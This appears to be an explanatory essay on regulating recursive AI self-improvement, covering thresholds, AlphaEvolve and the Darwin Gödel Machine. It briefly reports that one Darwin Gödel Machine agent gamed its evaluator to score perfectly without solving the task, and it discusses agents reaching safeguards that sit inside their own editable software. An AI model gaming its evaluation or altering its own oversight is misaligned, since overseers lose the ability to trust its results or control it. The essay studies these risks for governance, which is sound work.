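# Governing recursive self-improvement through thresholds for autonomy, access and self-modification

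## What recursive self-improvement is and what a regulatory threshold does

Recursive self-improvement is when AI helps build better AI, which in turn contributes more to building the next generation. In programming, a recursive procedure takes its own output as its next input. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compares recursion in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* to tracing ancestors, where you ask who someone's parents are, then ask the same question about the parents, and so on.

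Partial self-improvement is already routine. AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and check results, while people set the goals, approve the changes or supply the missing steps. In full self-improvement, an AI system would plan and carry out the development of its own successor without people. No leading company claims to have achieved this. Regulators who want to act somewhere between the two need a threshold, a stated condition at which a duty begins, such as a duty to report or to stop. Thresholds are hard to write, partly because companies, researchers and legislators use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things.

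### From Good's argument to today's definitions

The mathematician I. J. Good made the founding argument about recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 essay that some catalogues date to 1966 (Good, 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

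Recursive improvement leads to an intelligence explosion only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. The philosopher David Chalmers called this premise the proportionality thesis in 2010, according to Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of 28 works. Suppose the first round of recursive improvement adds 10 points on some test, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. If r is one half, the later rounds add 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 10/(1 − r) = 20 without ever passing it. If r is above one, each round adds more than the last and the total grows without limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) bases its definition on a broadly similar quantity, a "recursive reproduction number", so that self-amplifying improvement begins at a stability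 boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

Nobody knows where the real ratio stands. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the bottlenecks that might stall an acceleration, such as shortages of data or computing power, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

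The term came later than the argument. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it. He meant something narrower than most people do now. As Lermen points out in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to mean a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. A model that writes training code for a later model does not fit that definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which "self" means only that the process refers back to itself, and it is enough for AI to help with its own research and development.

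The METR researchers found at least three meanings of "recursive self-improvement" in current use. Some people, including Elon Musk, use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough that the growth rate keeps rising, and a third group reserves it for full autonomy. The researchers gave up on it as a technical term.

Companies also define recursive self-improvement (RSI) inconsistently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats RSI as a matter of degree, referring to both "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI", and *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of it in today's systems. These statements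 alone don't establish that OpenAI is well ahead, because they may differ only in how each company uses the term.

Other definitions depend on what the system changes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* covers an AI that improves its own architecture, training process or code, becomes meaningfully more capable and then does this again. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that the system take part in modifying itself, keep the modification and use the revised version next time, so an agent that saves better instructions for itself would qualify.

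An amendment submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives covers AI that could improve AI autonomously, or "substantially facilitate" such improvement, but only where this creates a reasonable risk of listed harmful consequences. The Office of Congressman Pat Harrigan describes a bill with a simpler focus on how much companies use AI in their internal research, including work without human review.

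### The development loop, step by step

A model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a request, into an output, such as text or code. Its weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what it does. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model (prompts, tools, memory, control code) that makes it an agent, a system that can act over many steps. An evaluator is the test or scoring program used to decide whether a proposed change counts as an improvement. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release.

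A team that wants a better model goes round a loop like this:

1. Choose a goal. People still do most of this. OpenAI states that people set its research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its coding agents produce.
2. Propose a change, such as a new training method. Agents can do this inside a problem that someone else has framed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving agents an open question, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it, in 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing. People had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.
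3. Write the code. AI now does most of this at Anthropic (over 80% of merged code in May 2026, by the company's own count), while engineers direct and review.
4. Run the training or the experiment. Agents can watch runs and repair faults, though people step in often. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.
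5. Evaluate the result. A program does the scoring, and sometimes another model acts as judge. People decide what the score measures.
6. Decide whether to adopt the change. An automated reviewer at Anthropic reads proposed code first, but people remain the bottleneck, because agents produce code faster than anyone can review it.
7. Deploy the result in the next round. Researchers and agents start again at the first step with a better tool. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

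AI is strongest where the goal and the evaluator are both fixed. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real-world training speedups, but they show how far an agent can get when it can propose, test and revise changes by itself.

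The last step makes the process recursive. Most research agents improve a product, such as a piece of code that they make faster, but leave the research process unchanged. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes recursion as applying the research process to itself. Even then, a real company has jobs that do not fit easily into seven steps. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

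### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026 Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes on AI policy in his own name, distinguished weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for further railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened.

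Ball thinks even weak recursion could speed up AI progress beyond anything seen so far and raise the risks from the most capable systems. He supports audits, public disclosures, outside evaluators inside the largest companies, and laws that keep people in control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI to make better AI. Such a ban would bind his employer, which is a reason to check his policy conclusions carefully, though it has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.

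Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the company's merged code in May 2026. Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. If any feedback counts, it is. By Anthropic's own definition it isn't, because people still decided what to build. If the test is a growth rate that keeps rising, the share of code isn't enough to decide, because it doesn't show whether each round of help leads to a larger one. Yudkowsky's older definition excludes it, because Claude was editing the company's software and not the algorithm it was running on.

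Experts are similarly divided over this trend. In an Associated Press explainer carried by Mint, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, saw the process approaching full autonomy as AI does a rising share of the research.

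Ball's distinction is least helpful for cases between weak and strong recursion. Suppose a company has a person approve every change before it is adopted, but too quickly to read any of them. The recursion would nominally be weak. Ball asks for human control that is real, not just nominal, which seems right, but a regulator would still need a way to tell the two apart. Speed is also separate from autonomy. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, people continue to set research directions while efficiency gains compound, so a rule that applied only to strong recursion could miss a very large acceleration. Conversely, a fully autonomous system that was short of computing power might improve slowly.

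### Licences, bans and thresholds

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before doing something. A pharmacy needs one to open, and the authority can attach conditions or revoke it. A ban forbids an activity outright. A threshold leaves an activity open until it meets a stated condition, then imposes a duty. American banks, for instance, must report cash transactions above $10,000, even though these transactions are legal and the customer needs no permit. Rules often combine these tools, and a threshold can also determine who needs a licence or where a ban begins.

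Recursive self-improvement makes licensing difficult because an authority examines a particular system at a particular time, and self-improvement keeps replacing that system. The authority could avoid constant reapproval by licensing the company instead, but it would learn less about any single change.

A ban on recursive self-improvement has to define the term. The broad definition would outlaw ordinary coding assistants at AI companies. Under the strict definition, the ban would cover something no company yet claims to do, and an inspector might recognise the offence only once a system had built its successor.

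A threshold can mark a point in between if somebody can measure it. Anthropic writes that a credible pause in AI development must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The same goes for thresholds generally. If the company alone takes the measurement and decides what it means, its duty depends on its own judgement of itself.

### Autonomy, access and modification

An autonomy threshold depends on how much AI development work a system does without human direction or review. Learner drivers face a similar limit, since they may not drive alone even if they can steer well. To set such a threshold, a regulator needs a scale for measuring autonomy. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's catalogue of occupations, breaks AI research into over sixty tasks. It rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from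 end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves.

The level chosen can determine whether a duty applies to a company. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, which it described in terms close to Epoch AI's level 4. Naam notes that the company's graph showed no tasks in the fully autonomous category. A duty that began when a tenth of the work reached level 4 would therefore already apply to Anthropic, but the same duty set at level 5 would not. Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are quite subjective, and a company near a legal threshold would have a strong incentive to give itself a lower rating.

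An access threshold depends on what a system can reach, such as computing power, model weights, training code, credentials or the internet. Hospitals similarly let any nurse onto the ward but require a second signature for the controlled-drugs cabinet, without anyone having to prove that the nurse is dangerous. For an AI agent, the trigger might be permission to start large training runs or to copy the weights of an unreleased model.

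A modification threshold depends on which parts of itself or its successor a system may change, and by how much. A homeowner can usually repaint a wall without asking anyone but needs a permit to remove a load-bearing one. Similarly, a rule could allow an AI system to edit its prompts but require approval for any edit to its evaluator, which is a strong candidate for restriction. *ReSI* (2026) reports that recent surveys distinguish bounded self-refinement, where an outside evaluator stays fixed, from open-ended improvement, where the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Zittrain raises the worry that each new AI might refine the definition of "better", and that after a few generations the descendants could differ a good deal from what anyone had wanted.

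A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests, regardless of what its owner uses it for or connects it to. A training-compute threshold depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP. For example, a US Senate bill covers systems whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Congress Docket's summary.

A model's training compute and existing capability test results stay the same when it moves from a chat window into an agent with the credentials to start training runs. Rewriting the scaffold can make an agent more effective without adding to its training compute, and a capability test will detect the gain only if someone reruns it with the new scaffold. Partly for this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions. They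 warn against simply multiplying the three into one risk score, because people can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy.

The older measures are easier to apply. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and an outside laboratory can test a model's capabilities without knowing much about the company that made it. Evidence of autonomy, access and modification is in the company's internal logs, permission settings and code histories, so a regulator has to inspect those records or trust someone who can.

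## Automated search for better models: AutoML and AlphaEvolve

Engineers began automating parts of AI design well before language models could write useful code. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes technical choices an engineer would otherwise make by hand. One aim was to let people without specialist knowledge use neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most modern AI. Neural architecture search, a part of AutoML, chooses a network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, what each layer does and how they connect.

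The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) describes these methods in terms of a search space (the set of designs the software may consider), a search strategy (how it chooses which design to try next) and a way of estimating each design's performance. The simplest way to estimate performance is to train the network and test it on data it hasn't seen, which takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of designs.

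Zoph and Le ran an early search of this kind in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). One neural network, the controller, generated designs for other networks. The researchers trained each network on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small photographs into ten categories, and used its accuracy as the reward for adjusting the controller. They trained 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) and tried 12,800 designs in total. An enlarged version of the best design misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs.

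Later surveys give different figures for the computing time used. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), which draws on 1,000 papers, reports two weeks on 800 GPUs, or 11,200 GPU-days. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports 22,400 GPU-days for what appears to be the same search, and only 27 GPU-days for a later method.

Zoph and Le used AI to improve AI, but their search produced a better photograph sorter, which couldn't design networks and so couldn't help run the next search.

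### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches over computer programs, using a language model to propose changes. It grew out of FunSearch, a 2023 system from the same company. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. FunSearch worked on a single function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of suggestions from its language model, and did no better with a larger model. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of suggestions, and gets better results as the underlying model improves. This last difference makes recursion possible. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models, so improving Gemini improves AlphaEvolve, which can in turn work on the software that trains Gemini.

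A search goes like this:

1. An engineer writes a starting program, marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and supplies an evaluator. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. Code outside the marked blocks stays fixed.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, plus a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit by giving a passage to find and a passage to replace it with. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
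4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it. Engineers can put the easy tests first, so that bad programs drop out cheaply. Evaluating one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again. The database keeps some variety as well as the top scorers, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that a later one needs.

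When the researchers turned off AlphaEvolve's repeated selection and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got significantly worse on both problems they tested. The full system found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

### What Google got back

The clearest case of recursion is AlphaEvolve's improvement of a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy calculation on an AI chip. This one multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing tile sizes, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real chips. With the winning rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule Google's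 experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The search took days, whereas engineers had previously needed several months.

The gain from speeding up a kernel is limited by the kernel's share of training time. A 23% speedup reduces the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the total, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. To find further savings, AlphaEvolve would have to work on other parts of the training process, and someone would have to write an evaluator for each.

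Google also used AlphaEvolve to decide which machine in a data centre should take each job. A machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of memory, and the leftover memory then sits idle. Suppose a job would use a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine this score, and the job tends to go to the machine that scores highest:

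score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free has *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1 and scores −5.8. The first machine scores higher because the job would use up its cores and memory evenly. Google tested the rule in a simulator, deployed it across all its data centres and found that it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. That capacity serves all of Google's work, so only some of the benefit can have gone to AI.

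Two other results were less direct. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a kernel at the core of most language models, by 32% in one configuration. It also sped up the code around the kernel by 15%. Google was using that configuration to run a finished model, so the gain didn't make training faster. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming AI chip, though Google's ordinary design software independently detected the same redundancy.

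Google made all these measurements itself. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models as moderate so far, and estimate that each cycle of improving AlphaEvolve takes months.

### Later versions and imitators

By May 2026, Google's chip designers were using AlphaEvolve regularly, according to Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026). AlphaEvolve had also found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, where earlier efforts had taken months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used it to train and run models of molecular forces roughly four times as fast. These figures come from the company that sells AlphaEvolve, and the speedups may partly reflect how much room for improvement the customers' code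 had. The report gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

The evidence on compilers, which translate human-written code into instructions for a processor, is more detailed. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rule a compiler uses to decide whether to copy a function's code into the place that calls it. After a day and a half of searching, the new rule made one of Google's search applications 5.23% smaller than the human-written rule did. It was 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for the original, although it did a narrower job.

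Making programs faster was harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled at a rule 2.4% worse than the standard one. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat the standard rule from scratch, even after about a week. It got past that plateau once the researchers gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule as a starting point. This is a small example of one generation of AI building on the work of another, with people passing the work between them.

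Other groups have built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks and performs well with models that anyone can download. But *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares several systems that test ideas in simulators or similar harnesses, and finds production deployment reported only for AlphaEvolve. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

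### Why the loop is partial

People choose the problem, write the evaluator and decide whether to deploy the result. Choosing the problem can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead to valid solutions. At Google, experts confirmed that the final FlashAttention code was correct for every possible input, and chip designers checked the circuit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this kind of arrangement "human-on-the-loop", meaning that software produces the score while people audit the outcomes and control deployment.

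AlphaEvolve doesn't change its own goal either. If the evaluator measures only speed, a program that runs slightly faster but uses ten times the memory will score higher. AlphaEvolve can't add memory use to the score, so an engineer has to do it.

A regulator would need to be careful about what counts as a goal, though. In the matrix multiplication search, AlphaEvolve rewrote the loss function, the quantity that the candidate program minimises. The evaluator, which counted multiplications, stayed the same. A law against AI that "changes its own objective" could plausibly cover this edit, even though the goal set by humans did not change. AlphaEvolve can also revise some of the instructions in its own prompts, which does change part of its scaffold. This gives it some control over itself, but much less than [agents that rewrite their own code](#) have.

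### Testing a ban, a licence and the three thresholds

A law banning AI that improves the training of AI would cover AlphaEvolve, because a Gemini model wrote code that shortened Gemini's training. It would probably also cover tools that nobody considers dangerous. Kernel engineers have long used autotuners, programs that try many settings and keep the fastest. Google's compiler already used a small neural network to make the copying decision that Magellan took on, and similar tools can work on the compilers that prepare AI training code. Limiting the ban to language models would exempt these tools, but not ordinary coding assistants. The ban would also be hard to enforce by inspecting the finished product, because AlphaEvolve's output is a few lines of ordinary code that a person could have written.

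A licence triggered by training compute would miss an AlphaEvolve search. The search uses existing models and needn't train a new one, so Google would need no licence beyond any it already held for Gemini. The trigger wouldn't capture the resulting improvement either. Better tiling changes the order in which a chip does its arithmetic but not the calculation itself, so the next Gemini would finish training sooner with essentially the same number of operations. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so a fixed compute trigger lets through more capable models over time.

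Regulators could license the search tool, but anyone can download an open-source version. They would have to license a method that works as easily on a payments company's software as on a frontier model.

AlphaEvolve crosses the self-modification threshold more clearly than the autonomy or access thresholds, provided that self-modification includes any change to the software that trains a system's successor. AlphaEvolve stays below the threshold if self-modification includes only changes to the evaluator or direct edits to the model's weights.

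AlphaEvolve might cross an autonomy threshold applied to single tasks, because it tuned the kernel for days without anyone approving each edit. It probably wouldn't cross one based on the share of a company's whole research effort, since people framed every problem. The kernel search would cross an access threshold that covered running AI-written code on AI chips, but nothing in the published design would trigger one that covered only copying model weights, holding credentials or starting large training runs.

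Regulators could also set a modification threshold by the size of the gain, for instance by requiring a report whenever AI-written changes cut a model's training time by more than 10%. Klarna's doubling of training speed would then trigger a report and Google's 1% cut would not, even though a payments company's model is much less likely to lead to a more capable successor. Regulators would therefore need to specify which models the rule covers. They would also need to add gains together, because 69 successive cuts of 1% would halve training time without any one of them triggering a report.

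## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which edits whatever program an engineer gives it, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that modified its own scaffold, so that each version wrote the next. The weights of the underlying language model never changed, so all the improvement came from better tools and instructions around it.

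The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for a real coding agent, because a new testing tool might help one model and hinder another, and nobody can tell which without trying it. Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof requirement and tested each new version on programming tasks instead. They took the idea of keeping many lineages alive at once from Darwin.

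### The algorithm

A run begins with an archive containing one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. An agent has a better chance if it solves more tasks and if it has few working children.
2. Diagnose a weakness. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
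3. Edit the scaffold. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child. It attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, another 50. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the most promising children attempted 200 in total.
5. Return the child to the archive. It has to run and be able to edit code, but it can score lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing a given parent is proportional to a weight. If *a* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children, then:

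weight = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks (0.047). The system therefore keeps returning to weak agents with few children. This mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

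### What the system gained

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it, so part of its apparent gain was luck or specialisation.

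The agent made the kind of edits that a software engineer might make. It learned to view part of a file and replace one passage instead of overwriting the whole file. Later versions attempted a task several times and called a model again to pick the best attempt.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. These scores are for the same selection tasks, on which the starting agent got 20% and 14%:

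| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best test of recursion is the version in which the starting agent makes every edit, because it keeps improved agents from making further improvements. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so ordinary search could produce nearly two-thirds of the gain and recursion added at most 11 points. Some of those 11 points may come from higher spending, since a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run without self-improvement cost about $10,000.

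The SWE-bench scores need more caution now than they did in 2025. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, the version used here, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked had tests that reject correct solutions, though OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* in September 2026. Prior exposure probably can't explain the whole rise in scores, since the first and last agents used the same model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, which is some independent evidence of improvement.

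### The frozen model

When the researchers ran a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the best SWE-bench scaffold, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the starting scaffold. A capability test that used only the starting scaffold would have missed most of that ability.

On Polyglot the scaffold mattered much less. The system had evolved there with OpenAI's o3-mini, and when the researchers substituted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold scored 33.3% and the starting one 32.0%. A gain of about one point is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the improvements generalise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold did slightly better than o3-mini in the evolved one, so changing the model raised the score at least as much as 80 rounds of self-editing did.

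Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script and so update the model. They did not try this, partly because of the computing it would take.

The researchers ran every agent in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and limited each agent's running time and network access. They monitored the agents' changes to their own code, kept a record of each agent's ancestry and did not use the agents for real development work. They found no harmful behaviour, but warn that scaled-up versions could be unsafe.

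### Later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine left several parts of its process fixed, and its successors allow some of them to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two that change how or when the scaffold evolves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, so there may be no finished version to inspect beforehand.

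The most direct successor is *Hyperagents*, by a team that includes some of the same researchers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the original system relied on a fixed procedure for deciding what to improve, and on the assumption that an agent that gets better at the test also gets better at editing itself. That assumption is plausible for coding, but an agent that learned to write better poetry wouldn't become better at rewriting its own code as a result.

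A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements in one program, and can edit both. On Polyglot, the hyperagent system's gains were comparable to those of the original Darwin Gödel Machine. It also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. During these runs, it developed a persistent memory and ways of tracking its own performance. The researchers then moved the evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, where they were still effective at producing better agents. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that proposes improvements.

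This is better evidence of recursion than a rising coding score, because skill at making improvements carried over. But the model was again frozen, and the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents were fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### A ladder of what a system can change

Based on these systems, modification thresholds could be ordered by what an agent can change, from the notes it keeps for itself up to the software that is supposed to control it. Most of the examples below come from Chen and colleagues' July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers.

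| What changes | What this affects | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompts | The notes and instructions the model reads | Reflexion, which stores written lessons from earlier attempts |
| Scaffold | The tools and control code around the model | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Weights | The model itself | Self-Rewarding Language Models, which learn from answers they have written and judged |
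| Training procedure | How the next model learns | A-Evolve-Training, which chose data and training recipes |
| Evaluator | What counts as an improvement | Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves agents and evaluators together |
| Oversight software | The permissions, logs and stop controls | A possibility in principle |

An example on the ladder shows that someone has built such a system, but is little evidence of how well it works. Even changes to memory can fail to improve performance. In one benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite, reusable instructions written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference.

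Over several weeks, A-Evolve-Training ran four rounds of further training on a model with 30 billion weights without human intervention. It proposed changes, launched the training runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. During the run, the system's internal measure kept reaching new highs while the external score stayed flat, and the system stopped treating a high internal score as a good sign. People had set the objective and the range of changes it could consider.

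The order of the ladder is debatable. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat scaffold code as a deeper layer than weights. Regulators have a good reason to put weights higher, since an inspector can read and reverse a change to the scaffold, but nobody can directly read what a changed weight means.

The evaluator should rank high because it steers all the other changes. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent gamed its evaluation and got a perfect score without solving the underlying problem. A rule that only people may change the evaluator should therefore cover the scoring program and everything else the evaluator relies on. Whoever controls the evaluator should also check the best results another way before accepting them.

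Oversight software is at the top because a system that can change it may be able to remove the limits on everything below. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that an agent can, in principle, reach any safeguard that runs inside its own software. If so, a company that keeps its permission checks in the scaffold and lets the agent edit the scaffold has also given the agent access to its own oversight. The solution is to run the checks outside the agent's software, as a sandbox does.

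### Who checks the changes

The ladder leaves out who approves a change, which is one of the survey's two axes. The first axis is what the system improves. Of the 1,250 papers, 393 concern a system's behaviour in use, 340 its training, 318 its evaluator and 139 the research process itself. The other 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. The second axis is how closed the loop is, which ranges from a person reviewing every change to the system generating, validating and applying changes without human review. The human-on-the-loop arrangement that Google used for AlphaEvolve falls in between.

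Nearly all the published work is in the middle category. Closed loops are rare, and Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential kind to be one where the system also rewrites its own evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine is hard to classify because nobody approved individual edits during a run, but people monitored the experiment and kept the agents out of real use. The survey covers only what companies publish, so it may well miss the most advanced systems.

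A modification threshold should probably use both axes. If an agent rewrites its prompts without review, logging the changes may be enough. A change to a training procedure might be acceptable if a qualified person examines it first, but would be much less acceptable if the system applies it automatically.

### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that capable AI systems would often have reasons to refuse. His argument turns a familiar worry around. If people should fear a more capable AI with different goals, then so should an AI that is thinking of building one. (Salib allows that words like "fear" may be metaphors here, since his argument needs only systems that act as if they had goals.)

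Copying the goal into the successor may not solve the problem. Suppose an AI is rewarded for making paper clips and comes to value bending metal, because that earned it rewards. It trains a better successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. By the first AI's standards, the successor is a failure and a competitor for metal. Salib cites a real experiment in which an AI learned to collect keys to open chests, then kept collecting them when there were far more keys than chests.

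Salib expects an AI to acquire three abilities in order of increasing difficulty: recognizing this risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. An AI would therefore understand the danger before it could prevent it, and would hold off on improving itself. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

Salib's argument is about systems that choose whether to improve themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such choice, because the researchers' program instructed each parent to edit itself. Salib excludes this kind of case in a footnote, where he calls it a serious danger that people might improve AI using narrow AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals. The experiment therefore doesn't refute him, but his argument offers little reassurance about systems like this one.

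The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scaffold through directed edits and selection, apparently without needing a view about its own goals. This is another difficulty for Salib, who expects awareness of risk to come before self-improvement because he thinks deliberate self-improvement requires it. Selection would also work against reluctance, since an agent that declined to edit itself would leave no descendants.

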